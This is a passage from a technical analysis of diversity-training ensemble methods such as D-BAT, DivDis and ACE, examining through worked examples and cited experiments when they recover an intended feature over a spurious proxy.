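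The three objectives differ in how many labelings minimize them. Suppose there are 100 target photographs, the first head is a background classifier that labels half of them as cows, and the second head can label them in any way. Of the 2^100 possible labelings, only the exact opposite of the first head's minimizes D-BAT's term. For DivDis with an expected share of one half, the second head must label 25 photographs in each half as cows, which about 1.6 × 10^28 labelings do. For ACE with a bound of 5% per group, the second head must disagree with the first on at least five photographs in each half, which all but about one labeling in two billion do.

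D-BAT's term identifies a single labeling, which is right at only one mix rate. ACE's term is compatible with the true labeling at almost any mix rate, but also with almost every other labeling.

Which heads ACE finds must therefore depend heavily on inductive bias. Daniels and colleagues expect training on confident labels to push the boundary between a head's two answers into regions with little data. They suggest, citing the natural abstraction hypothesis, that human concepts also have their boundaries there, which would favor clean concepts over blends. They acknowledge that disagreement alone may not be enough, since heads can fit the training labels while learning to disagree because of unrelated features.

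### The theory behind D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from discrepancy, a concept from the theory of adapting a model to new data. They assume that at least one rule, h*, is optimal on both the training distribution and the target distribution. The first head's error on target data is then its rate of disagreement with h*. Since h* fits the training data, this rate cannot exceed the highest rate of disagreement between the first head and any rule that fits:

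target error of head 1 ≤ maximum, over all rules h that fit the training data, of the disagreement between head 1 and h.

We can estimate the right-hand side by training a second head to fit the training data and disagree with the first as much as possible. This bound is tighter than those based on older versions of discrepancy because the older versions take the maximum over all rules, including those that get the training data wrong.

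The bound limits how wrong the first head can be but does not show that the second head is right. Pagliardini and colleagues also describe the method as reducing the worst-case error of the better head, written as a minimum over heads of a maximum over consistent rules. Adding the rule most distant from the first head cannot reduce that quantity, because the new head's worst-case error is at least as large as the first head's. For an ensemble, the order should be reversed to a maximum over rules of a minimum over heads, since the designers pick a head after learning something about h*. This quantity is worst-case coverage, which a distant second head can improve. In the cow table, with all four kinds of photograph equally common, the background head alone leaves the animal rule at distance 1/2. Adding the animal rule, the most distant one, reduces the worst case to the 1/4 found earlier for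 this pair.

This example also shows that D-BAT can find the right rule at m = 0.5, although the true concepts do not minimize its diversity term. If the second head must fit the training data and can use only the animal and the background, the animal rule is the candidate that disagrees most with the background rule.

Actual training replaces the requirement to fit the data with a trade-off, set by the weight α. Consider a second head that can use only these two features, a first head that is certain of the background rule, and balanced classes. For a cow on grass, the training labels favor "cow" with weight 1. The diversity term favors "camel" with weight α(1 − m), because a share 1 − m of the target photographs show the usual pairings. The total loss is lowest when the second head gives "cow" a probability of

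1 / (1 + α(1 − m)).

This is above one half as long as α < 1/(1 − m). For a cow on sand, only the diversity term applies, and it favors "cow" because the first head predicts "camel". The second head's most likely labels therefore match the animal rule under the same condition, which is α < 2 when m = 0.5.

The theorem in *Agree to Disagree* covers an easier case, in which two binary features both equal the label in training and the first head uses one of them. The theorem is that the second head will then use the other. It is stated for target data spread evenly over every combination of features and label absent from training, which would include inputs where the features agree but the label is reversed. The proof uses only inputs where the features disagree, so it establishes the result for m = 1.

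Pagliardini and colleagues ran experiments with α between one millionth and 1, all within the limit above. In one set of images, each joined a handwritten digit to a piece of clothing, and the target data paired the two at random, so m was about 0.5. The better D-BAT head still recognized the clothing with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training. With cars and trucks instead of clothing, the figures were 73.3% and 50.0%.

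The calculation assumes that the second head cannot distinguish a target photograph of a cow on grass from a training photograph of one. Real networks often can, for example if a different camera took the target photographs. The head can then fit every training label and contradict the first head on target data without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when distinguishing the two datasets is easier than using another feature, and they give this as a reason larger networks needed a smaller α.

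The theory counts disagreements, but training minimizes a smooth loss instead, because a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) restates D-BAT's goal as α times the rate of disagreement with the first head on target data, minus the error rate on training data. Marchant and colleagues note that nobody has proved that minimizing D-BAT's smooth loss also achieves this goal. They prove that two related losses do not always do so, and they propose one that does when the model can represent any function and training approaches the optimum. In almost 80% of their tests, the proposed loss achieved a larger gap between target and training disagreement than existing losses. The tests concerned bounding a model's error and did not examine whether an ensemble contains the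 intended rule.

### More than two heads

Three heads choosing between two labels cannot all disagree with one another, which is D-BAT's ideal, because at least two of them must give the same label to any given input. When the three do not all agree, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagree on average at a rate of at most 2/3. Therefore, no mix rate allows three true concepts to minimize D-BAT's term for every pair.

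When D-BAT trains a third head, it averages the diversity term over the two earlier ones. Suppose those two confidently disagree about a photograph. If the third head gives "cow" a probability of p, the average is close to

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1/2. The term thus pushes the third head toward indecision on the very inputs that separate the first two. Where the first two agree, it pushes the third toward the opposite answer, even if both are right.

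If three balanced concepts are independent on the target data, each pair disagrees on half of the inputs and has zero mutual information, so the three true concepts minimize DivDis's diversity term. But this requires every pair to be independent, which is unlikely for real features such as animal, background and weather in a given collection of photographs.

ACE's formula also allows more heads, but the number of disagreement groups grows quickly. F heads produce 2^F − 2 groups, so two heads produce 2, four produce 14 and ten produce 1,022. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target images. If the disagreement groups are assumed to make up 10% of a batch in total, divided evenly and rounded down, each group gets three images with two heads. With four heads, each group gets none and the diversity term disappears. Pooling the groups or using much larger batches would avoid this. Their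 proofs cover two concepts, and all their experiments used two heads.

### Tests at different mix rates

Benoit and colleagues tested whether these conditions matter in practice. They used the images that pair a digit with a vehicle. In training, every 0 appeared next to a car and every 1 next to a truck. They varied how often the target data broke this pairing, trained small image networks with each method, and measured how well the best head recognized vehicles on separate images with random pairings. To compare the losses fairly, they also built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another, as D-BAT does.

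D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of all the methods fell to chance, as expected. The pattern was similar for images with coats and dresses instead of vehicles.

Benoit and colleagues gave the diversity terms large weights in these experiments, including α = 5 for D-BAT. This is above the limit of 2 calculated earlier for a mix rate of 0.5, but it doesn't seem to explain D-BAT's poor results there, since choosing the best weight separately for each mix rate made no meaningful difference. A lower weight keeps the second head from contradicting correct labels, but it also weakens the pressure to learn a new feature.

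The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where the heads had to recognize hair color.

| Mix rate of target data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted mix rate, but each method's results at mix rates of 0.5 and 1 differed by less than two points, and DivDis-Seq matched D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. Unbalanced classes may explain this. If the target data had the same proportions as in the experiments of Daniels and colleagues, hair color and gender were nearly independent even when they always disagreed, so DivDis would have penalized the true pair only slightly.

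The comparison by Daniels and colleagues is broader. It covers six datasets with complete correlation, each at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three training runs for every configuration:

- a toy problem with points in a plane;
- digits joined to clothing;
- digits joined to vehicles;
- Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds;
- CelebA;
- MultiNLI, in which the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another and the proxy is the presence of words such as "not".

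They used the true labels to assign each head to a concept, then measured how well the two heads together matched both concepts. This measure is stricter than containment, which concerns only the intended concept.

The results mostly followed the proofs. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with an assumed bound of 10% beat all the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its performance fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, including D-BAT's ideal of 1, but did poorly at lower mix rates. A bound that is far too low still satisfies the condition in the proof, so the decline of the 10% version must have another cause. A plausible cause is the large number of minimizers, since a low bound leaves most of the target data unconstrained.

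Daniels and colleagues also found that separate bounds for each group worked better than pooling the groups on the balanced datasets and worse on the unbalanced ones, as expected from the condition on each group.

The comparison may have favored ACE. The researchers tuned the weight of each diversity term at the datasets' usual mix rates, mostly near 0.5, and reused it at the other rates. They chose the weight without target labels, by minimizing the total loss on held-out data. This suits ACE because its held-out loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly, while the strength of that relationship depended on the mix rate for DivDis and D-BAT. Another reason for D-BAT's low median score, in their view, is that the method depends on the first head learning one concept cleanly, which is less likely when neither concept is much simpler than the other.

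### Estimating the mix rate

Designers who knew the mix rate could choose a suitable objective or set ACE's bound just below that rate. But measuring the rate directly requires knowing both the intended rule and the proxy, which the ensemble is supposed to find.

Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the mix rate from ACE's own loss. They train with a range of assumed bounds, compare the loss on held-out data, and take the highest bound before the loss rises as the estimate. While the bound is no higher than the true mix rate, there are enough inputs on which the concepts disagree to fill the selected groups, and the loss should stay about the same. Above the true rate, the groups must include inputs on which the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. With the 99% confident heads in the table and a true mix rate of 25%, ACE's term stays at 0.04 for every bound up to 25% and jumps to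 1.57 at 30%.

On their four image datasets, this gave a very strong signal for the two artificial ones, which join digits to clothing or vehicles, and a moderate signal for Waterbirds and CelebA. In practice the loss rises more gradually, so someone has to choose a threshold for how much of an increase is too much. Daniels and colleagues set it at the 20th percentile of the loss, but they acknowledge that they chose this ad hoc, using the true mix rates and test performance, which would not be available in a real application. The method also takes many training runs, and nobody has shown that the threshold works for other datasets or models.

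The estimate also assumes that the heads can disagree only by using the two concepts. If they can learn a third feature that varies across the target data, such as the lighting, they can keep disagreeing on held-out inputs as the bound rises. The loss would then stay low, and the designers would overestimate how often the intended rule and the proxy disagree.

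## What the objectives find in a two-feature linear problem

Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a two-dimensional problem that is simple enough to work out geometrically exactly which heads each objective finds. Benoit and colleagues used the same problem to compare DivDis with D-BAT.

Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The intended rule, h*, assigns label 1 when x₁ is above 0, and the proxy assigns label 1 when x₂ is below 0. In the cow example, x₁ could measure how much the animal looks like a camel, and −x₂ could measure how sandy the ground is.

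Both rules give 0 in the upper left quarter of the square and 1 in the lower right, the two quarters that hold the training points. The rules always disagree in the other two, the ambiguous quarters.

A head is a straight boundary through the center of the square. The proxy's boundary is horizontal (0°) and the intended rule's is vertical (90°). The boundaries that fit the training data run counterclockwise from one to the other. The diagonal, at 45°, labels a point 1 when x₁ > x₂, so it weighs both features equally. Past 90°, the boundary enters the training quarters and mislabels some of the points there. At 180° it is horizontal again but with the labels swapped, and this reversed proxy gets every training point wrong.

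Let t be the share of the ambiguous quarters that lies between a boundary and the horizontal axis, so t is 0 for the proxy, 1/2 for the diagonal and 1 for the intended rule. Two boundaries that fit the training data disagree only in the wedge between them. The mix rate m is the share of target inputs in the ambiguous quarters. If those inputs are spread evenly, boundaries at t and t′ disagree on a share m|t − t′| of the target data. On the full square m is 0.5, so a head at t has an accuracy of (1 + t)/2.

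### When the first head is the proxy

Benoit and colleagues assume that the first head has learned the proxy exactly, then examine where each method places the second head. Their target data range from the ambiguous quarters alone (m = 1) to the full square (m = 0.5). For values of m in between, they add to the ambiguous quarters a strip from each training quarter, taken along the vertical axis. At m = 0.75, each strip is a third as wide as the quarter.

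The DivDis analysis uses the sequential version, DivDis-Seq. The target data look the same after a half turn about the center, so every boundary through the center labels half of them 1. The penalty on label proportions is therefore always zero, and two heads are independent exactly when they disagree on half of the target data. The second head must then satisfy mt = 1/2, which gives t = 1/(2m).

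At m = 1 this gives t = 1/2, the diagonal, which is 75% accurate on the full square. At m = 0.5 it gives t = 1, the intended rule.

The angle follows from a triangle. For a boundary steeper than the diagonal, the part of the upper right quarter between the boundary and the vertical axis is a triangle of height 1. Its base is the tangent of the angle between the two lines, and its area is 1 − t. The tangent is therefore 2(1 − t) = (2m − 1)/m, and the boundary lies at

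90° − arctan((2m − 1)/m).

At m = 0.75, the tangent is 2/3, so the boundary is at 56.3°. The boundary has t = 2/3 and an accuracy of 83.3% on the full square. In general, the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(4m).

Accuracy on the target data is lower whenever m is above 0.5, because more of those inputs are ambiguous. It equals 3/2 − m, so at m = 1 the diagonal head classifies only half of the target inputs correctly. Yet this head fits every training label and has no mutual information with the proxy, so the training loss would not reveal that it is a mixed head.

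The proposition does not cover mix rates below 0.5. At those rates, no boundary that fits the training data can disagree with the proxy on half of the target inputs. The intended rule comes closest, so it has the lowest mutual information among the boundaries that fit. Turning the boundary past 90° would lower the diversity term further but cause some training errors.

D-BAT's term is lowest when the second head contradicts the proxy on every target input. At m = 1, the second head must therefore label every input in the upper right quarter 1 and every input in the lower left quarter 0. Every boundary from 90° to 180° does this, including the two that Benoit and colleagues name, the intended rule and the reversed proxy. Only the intended rule, at 90°, also fits the training labels, so D-BAT finds it, as they conclude.

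When m is below 1, some target inputs lie in the training quarters, where the proxy is right, so a head that contradicts the proxy there also contradicts the training labels. Benoit and colleagues treat both heads as completely certain, which makes D-BAT's diversity term infinite if the heads agree on even one target input. The second head must therefore be the reversed proxy, whatever the weight α on that term.

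| Mix rate | Second head of D-BAT | Accuracy on full square | Second head of DivDis-Seq | Accuracy on full square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intended rule (90°) | 100% | diagonal (45°) | 75% |
| 0.75 | reversed proxy (180°) | 50% | 56.3° | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | reversed proxy (180°) | 50% | intended rule (90°) | 100% |

### How much the D-BAT result depends on the weight

The argument for the reversed proxy works only if training errors add a finite loss. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a completely certain head that mislabels a training point also has an infinite loss. Both options then have infinite loss, so comparing them can't show which is better.

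The result is clearer when the second head has finite confidence. Suppose it is a logistic classifier, whose confidence grows smoothly with distance from its boundary, while the first head remains certain of the proxy. At m = 0.5, the total loss is lowest at the intended boundary when α is about 0.46. With a smaller α, the second head's boundary ends up between the diagonal and the vertical.

At α = 2, the training labels and the diversity term have equal and opposite effects in the training quarters. Swapping x₁ and x₂ then leaves the total loss unchanged, so the best boundary must treat the two features alike. It lies at 135°, gives the label 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 0, and mislabels half of the training points. Very large values of α turn the boundary almost all the way to the reversed proxy.

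So D-BAT fails at m = 0.5 because it trades off fitting the training data against disagreement, rather than requiring the fit. If the fit were strictly required, as in the formulation Pagliardini and colleagues start from, the second head would be the intended rule at every mix rate above zero.

Designers could watch for this by raising α until training errors appear and then lowering it slightly. In the square, this would leave the boundary close to vertical. It would find the intended rule only because that rule happens to be the last boundary that fits the training data as α rises.

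Benoit and colleagues tested the proposition by training linear classifiers on 500 labeled points and 5,000 target points, at mix rates of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq behaved as predicted. D-BAT matched the prediction at both ends of that range, but its boundary turned gradually from 90° toward 180° as the mix rate fell, instead of jumping to 180° as soon as the rate dropped below 1. They attribute the gradual change to the target data containing only a sample of points from the training quarters. Heads with finite confidence would also make the change gradual.

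### When the first head is the diagonal

The assumption that the first head learns the proxy suits photographs in which the background is easier to recognize than the animal, but in the square neither feature is simpler. Lee and colleagues describe the diagonal as the simplest boundary and say that existing methods learn it. Daniels and colleagues explain that, without a strong bias toward one concept, the default boundary stays as far as possible from the training points, so it runs straight through the inputs on which the concepts disagree.

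This makes the second head in DivDis-Seq as likely to be the proxy as the intended rule. These two rules are the boundaries farthest from the diagonal, and each disagrees with it on a share m/2 of the target data. At m = 1 that share is half, so DivDis-Seq scores both as perfectly independent of the first head. At lower mix rates, both are equally close to independence. D-BAT also ranks them equally if it has to fit the training labels, so its second head is equally likely to be either one.

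A third head can fix this at m = 0.5. If the first two heads are the diagonal and the proxy, the intended rule has the lowest total mutual information with them among the boundaries that fit. But at m = 1, the intended rule is the exact opposite of the proxy on the target data, and DivDis penalizes an exact opposite as heavily as a copy. The third head would instead lie halfway, by area, between the diagonal and either the proxy or the intended rule, so its accuracy on the full square would be at most 87.5%.

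### Two heads trained together

The original DivDis trains both heads at once. Lee and colleagues ran it with target data that filled the whole square. For roughly the first 100 steps, both heads learned to fit the training labels and resembled an ordinarily trained model. They then separated, one toward the horizontal boundary and the other toward the vertical, and the better head became substantially more accurate than an ordinarily trained model.

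The two heads went to the extremes because they are independent only if they disagree on half of the square. Boundaries that fit the training data can disagree only within the two ambiguous quarters, which make up exactly half of the square. The heads must therefore disagree throughout both quarters, which happens only when one boundary is horizontal and the other is vertical. Any other pair that fits the training labels has positive mutual information.

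The training labels fit every boundary from 0° to 90°, and the target data have no labels, so DivDis would find the same two heads whichever of these boundaries was intended. If the intended rule were the diagonal, each head would be only 75% accurate, although ordinary training would have found the right boundary. DivDis succeeds in the original task because the designers placed the intended rule at one end of the 0° to 90° range.

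The extreme pair also doesn't give the best coverage, even though it is the widest packing here. If the intended rule could be any boundary that fits, the extreme pair's worst case is the diagonal, at 75%. The best covering puts the heads closer together, at t = 1/4 and t = 3/4 (boundaries at 26.6° and 63.4°). This guarantees 87.5%, but neither head matches the vertical rule exactly.

With m = 1, the extreme pair loses its advantage. Two heads are then independent whenever their values of t differ by 1/2. Such pairs range from the proxy and the diagonal to the diagonal and the intended rule, so the better head can have an accuracy of 75% to 100% on the full square. Benoit and colleagues trained two DivDis heads together in this setting and found that neither learned the intended rule. On the full square, their two heads recovered both the proxy and the intended rule, as Lee and colleagues'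 heads had.

Lee and colleagues also tried a harder version in which they added noise to x₁ in the training data, so that the intended rule mislabels some training points while the proxy fits them all. One head still found the vertical boundary. Training the heads to be independent can thus recover a rule that fits slightly worse than the proxy, at least when that rule lies at the end of the arc.

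### From three heads to twenty

Three linear heads cannot all be independent of one another in this problem. Three boundaries through the center cut the square into three pairs of opposite wedges, which together contain all the target data. For two heads to be independent, the pair of wedges between their boundaries must hold half the data, and three pairs cannot each hold half. This is true at every mix rate, even for heads that ignore the training labels.

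With more than two heads, DivDis therefore cannot make every pair independent. Among boundaries that fit the training data, three heads have the lowest total mutual information on the full square when they are at 0°, 45° and 90°. The heads at 0° and 90° are independent, and each has a mutual information of 0.13 with the head at 45°. The third head raises the worst-case accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, but two better-placed heads could guarantee the same.

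The compromise also puts the diversity term in conflict with the training labels. Turning the horizontal boundary slightly past 0°, away from the diagonal, immediately reduces its mutual information with the diagonal and barely raises its mutual information with the vertical boundary. The diversity term alone would therefore push the outer heads out of the consistent set, and only the training loss keeps them in it. This conflict doesn't arise with two heads on the full square, because the extreme pair minimizes both the diversity term and the training loss.

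Minimizing mutual information also spaces the heads unevenly. With four heads, the outer two again lie at the ends, but the inner two lie at t = 0.28 and t = 0.72 instead of one third and two thirds, slightly closer to the pure features. The heads should not coincide, though, because the mutual information between two identical boundaries drops very steeply as soon as they separate.

The 20 linear heads that Lee and colleagues trained are consistent with this. They included the diagonal, which an ensemble of only two heads loses. Twenty heads would work about as well if the intended rule were any other boundary in the arc.

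### What depends on the square

Benoit and colleagues repeated their comparison with small neural networks that could learn curved boundaries. Each network had three fully connected layers, 40 units wide. D-BAT again found the intended rule only at m = 1, and DivDis-Seq found it at m = 0.5. D-BAT's networks misclassified some of the training data at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq's networks did not, and their boundaries rotated as the mix rate changed, much as the linear ones had.

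The successes do not require straight boundaries. Suppose the first head is the proxy, the target data fill the square, and the second head labels the training quarters correctly. The second head then agrees with the proxy on those quarters, which make up half of the square. To be independent, it must disagree with the proxy on the other half, so it must equal the intended rule. The same holds for D-BAT at m = 1.

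Restricting the heads to straight boundaries matters much more when both heads can vary. Flexible heads are independent on the full square if they fit the training labels, give opposite labels throughout the ambiguous quarters, and each assign the label 1 to any half of that region. For example, one head could label the outer half of each ambiguous quarter 1 and the inner half 0, while the other does the reverse. The two heads would be independent, and each would be 75% accurate. Only the networks' inductive bias makes such a pair less likely than the two pure features.

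Flexible heads could also learn oddly shaped boundaries in the sequential case at m = 1. DivDis-Seq then requires only that the second head disagree with the proxy on half of the ambiguous region, without specifying which half. Countless boundaries meet this requirement, and the diagonal is the only straight one.

The angle formula also needs target data that fill the ambiguous quarters. Daniels and colleagues use a version that imitates yes-or-no features by clustering the points in the middle of each quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A boundary at 50° passes more than six standard deviations from the centers of the ambiguous clusters, so it gives practically every target input the same label as the intended rule. It therefore counts as containment on the target data, even though it is only 79% accurate on the full square.

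Clustered target inputs make the choice between the two features sharper but leave the exact boundary undetermined. Target inputs that fill the quarters determine the boundary, but a small change in the mix rate moves the DivDis-Seq solution to a different blend of the two features. Designers who want the ensemble to contain exactly the intended hypothesis need both the right mix rate and target inputs close to the intended boundary.

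The assumption least likely to hold in other problems is that there is only one free angle. With one free angle, the set of consistent hypotheses has two ends, each using a single feature, so two heads can cover both. Suppose a third feature, x₃, also predicts every training label, and all three features vary independently in the target data. A head that uses only the first feature is then independent of one that uses only the second, but it is just as independent of any head that blends the second and third. If the intended rule uses only the second feature and the other head weights the second and third equally, that head is 75% accurate, even though DivDis's diversity term is already at its minimum. Three heads that fit the training labels and are all independent of one another would have to use one feature each, but designers would need to know that there were three features to separate.

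## How every head can mix the intended feature with proxies

In the square with two features, pushing two heads apart could separate the intended rule from the proxy. With more features or less varied training data, a set of heads can fit every training label and minimize the diversity loss, yet include no head that relies on the intended feature alone. Ordinary training makes this more likely because it tends to blend features that always agree.

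### Why a single model blends features

Suppose a linear model receives two features, both +1 for every training photograph of a camel and −1 for every training photograph of a cow. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it predicts "camel" when the score is positive. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give a score of exactly +1 on the camels and −1 on the cows, so infinitely many blends of the two features fit the training data equally well.

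Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, and in a linear model each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Every training input here is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a model that starts with both weights at zero keeps them equal and ends with each at 1/2. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting from small random weights instead gives nearly the same blend, because training never changes the difference between the two weights.

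When the features conflict, the equal blend has a score of zero, which favors neither class. Representing the proxy with larger numbers is enough to break the tie in its favor. If the proxy takes the values +3 and −3 instead, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and end at 0.1 for the intended feature and 0.3 for the proxy. The intended feature then contributes 0.1 to the training score, and the proxy contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. For a camel on grass, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model answers "cow".

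Lee and colleagues found this kind of blending in their three-feature experiment, where independently trained models mixed all the features and each DivDis head came closer to using a single one. If the features are yes-or-no and vary independently, an equal mix of the three is a majority vote, which matches any one of them on 75% of inputs.

So diversity training can undo blending. But the experiment measured only the correlation between a head's predictions and each feature separately. A head's predictions can depend on all three features without correlating with any one of them, as an example below shows.

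### Perpendicular heads that all blend

One way to make heads differ is to penalize similarity between their input gradients. A model's input gradient measures how quickly its score changes as each part of the input changes, so it indicates which features the model uses. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained sets of models with a penalty on the dot product of their gradients, summed over all pairs of models and all training examples. Unlike DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, this method needs no target data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, penalized the squared cosine of the angle between gradients instead. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, so for two linear models this penalty is zero exactly when their boundaries are perpendicular.

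The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each uses one feature. Turning both by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which are still perpendicular. On a training camel, where both features are 1, the rotated heads score 1.37 and 0.37, so both classify it as a camel. The same holds for every rotation of less than 45 degrees in either direction. All these pairs fit the training labels and avoid the penalty, but only the unrotated pair uses a single feature in each head.

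How much harm the mixing does depends on the target data. If the features are always exactly +1 or −1, it does none, because each rotated head's prediction still matches its main feature when the two conflict. If the features vary in strength and the target inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a head rotated by 30 degrees disagrees with the single-feature rule on 17% of them. The disagreement approaches 25% as the rotation nears 45 degrees.

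More varied training data shrink the range of possible rotations. In the square, the training points filled two quarters, including points where one feature was strong and the other barely present. A head with a negative weight mislabels some of those points. Without negative weights, no term in the dot product of two heads can be negative, so the heads can be perpendicular only if they share no feature, which leaves only the unrotated pair. The pair can therefore rotate through the full 90 degrees only if the features agree in strength as well as in sign.

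When four features are all equal in training, every head can be an even blend of them. Suppose each of four heads gives a weight of −1 to a different feature and +1 to the other three. Each head scores +2 on a training camel, and the heads are all perpendicular to one another. Four single-feature heads do no better on either measure. If the target inputs are spread evenly in all directions, any two blended heads disagree on exactly half of them, so their mutual information is zero and DivDis cannot distinguish the blends from the single features either. But each blended head is at least 60 degrees from the intended rule, so none agrees with it on more than two thirds of the inputs.

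Almost any set of perpendicular directions can be made to fit these training data by reversing the heads that score camels negatively. The labels determine the sign of each head but not how the set is rotated. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the set of models with perpendicular gradients grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which can approach a million for images. It concludes that a penalty encouraging perpendicular gradients needs something else to make the diversity meaningful.

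A gradient penalty can even disfavor the right pair. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves that the best classifiers for two independent underlying features need not have perpendicular input gradients. Suppose one measurement is z₁ and another is z₁ + z₂. The weights (1, 0) recover z₁ and (−1, 1) recover z₂, and these vectors are 135 degrees apart. Changing the units of one measurement also changes which weight vectors are perpendicular. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend putting all variables on a common scale first.

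### Independent heads that hide the intended feature

Rotations need features that vary continuously. Yes-or-no concepts allow a different kind of mixing, and it can leave every head at chance.

Suppose every camel in the training data stands on sand in sunshine, and every cow stands on grass under clouds. In the target data, animal, ground and weather are independent and balanced, so all eight combinations are equally common. Let 1 stand for camel, sand or sunshine, and 0 for cow, grass or clouds. The parity of the three concepts is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

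| Animal | Ground | Weather | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three heads could compute ground, weather and parity, and all three would fit the training labels. Each assigns label 1 to half of the target inputs, and the predictions of any two are independent, so both DivDis penalties are zero and the ensemble has reached the global minimum. Yet each head agrees with the animal rule in only four of the eight rows, which is no better than chance.

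The parity of the three heads' answers is exactly the animal concept. Someone who knew to combine the answers this way could recover the concept, but not by selecting a single head.

Many other sets do equally well. The training data fix the heads' labels for the first and last rows and leave six combinations ambiguous. If we start with heads for the three true concepts and rearrange these six combinations in any way, all eight patterns of answers remain equally common, so the loss does not change. For example, the heads might now treat a cow on sand in sunshine as they previously treated a camel on grass under clouds. There are 6! = 720 rearrangements, which give 120 different sets because the order of the three heads doesn't matter.

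With an expected label share of one half, exactly 120 sets of three rules based on the three concepts reach zero loss. Only 18 of them include the animal rule. In another 96, the best head is 75% accurate, and in the other six no head beats chance. With only two heads, 90 pairs reach zero loss, and nine of them include the animal rule. ACE has the same difficulty with three heads, because a rearrangement only swaps its six disagreement groups, so its loss stays the same if the groups have equal bounds.

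This problem disappears with two concepts, because only two combinations are ambiguous and exchanging them just swaps the two heads. With four concepts, there are 14 ambiguous combinations and 14!/4! (about 3.6 billion) sets, of which one in 858 includes the intended concept. Experiments with one intended feature and one proxy therefore cannot show how serious the problem is.

Training doesn't choose among the sets at random, so these fractions aren't probabilities. Parity is an awkward rule, since changing any one concept always changes the answer. Requiring that an extra sign of a camel never change a head's answer from "camel" to "cow" would exclude all the wrong sets. An inequality that Theodore Harris published in 1960 implies that, when the concepts are independent, two rules of this kind are never negatively correlated and are uncorrelated only if they share no concept. Three independent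 heads must then use one concept each. The same argument works for any number of concepts, provided there are as many heads. Designers can impose this restriction directly only if they already have the concepts as inputs. If the network receives pixels, they can only hope that its inductive bias favors rules that meet the restriction.

### The same obstacle in representation learning

Researchers have met this obstacle in learning disentangled representations. Such a representation describes an input with one number for each factor, such as an object's shape or position, so that changing one factor changes only its number. Many methods try to learn such representations from unlabeled data by making the numbers statistically independent.

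Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough to identify the factors behind a dataset. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many reversible transformations make every new factor depend on every old one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The simplest case is a rotation of independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance. A method given only the data therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the transformed ones.

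An ensemble has slightly more information, because its heads must fit the training labels. But in the three-concept example, those labels fix only two of the eight combinations. The rearrangements of the other six are a discrete counterpart of the theorem's transformations.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The methods largely achieved the independence that their penalties encourage. But random seeds and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They concluded that success requires inductive biases that suit both the model and the data, and asked other researchers to state these biases explicitly. The theorem still leaves separation possible in practice, since real data may have structure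 that a suitable model can exploit.

### Disagreement without a new feature

Heads can also appear diverse without learning different features. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles that average their members' predictions. In regression, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the variance of their predictions around the average. Suppose two members both correctly predict 10, then one moves to 15 and the other to 5. The members' average squared error and their diversity both rise from 0 to 25, but the average prediction is still 10, so the ensemble's error stays at 0. Training the ensemble on the error of its average therefore does nothing to prevent this shift.

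They call this learner collusion, and they tested for it by varying how heavily training rewarded diversity. As the objective approached the error of the averaged prediction, diversity rose abruptly, often far above that error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, without changing the average, typically removed about half the apparent diversity. Collusion also hurt accuracy. Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly on ImageNet reached 62.7%, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently.

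This exact form of collusion cannot occur in DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on the training data, because every head has to fit the labels by itself. Something similar can happen on the target data, which have no labels. For example, two heads could both add up the same two features, each +1 or −1. The sum is +2 or −2 on the training data, where the features agree, and 0 whenever they conflict. If one head answers "camel" for sums above −1 and the other only for sums above +1, both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on every conflicting input, even though their weights are identical. These heads are the "both" and "either" rules from the cow table.

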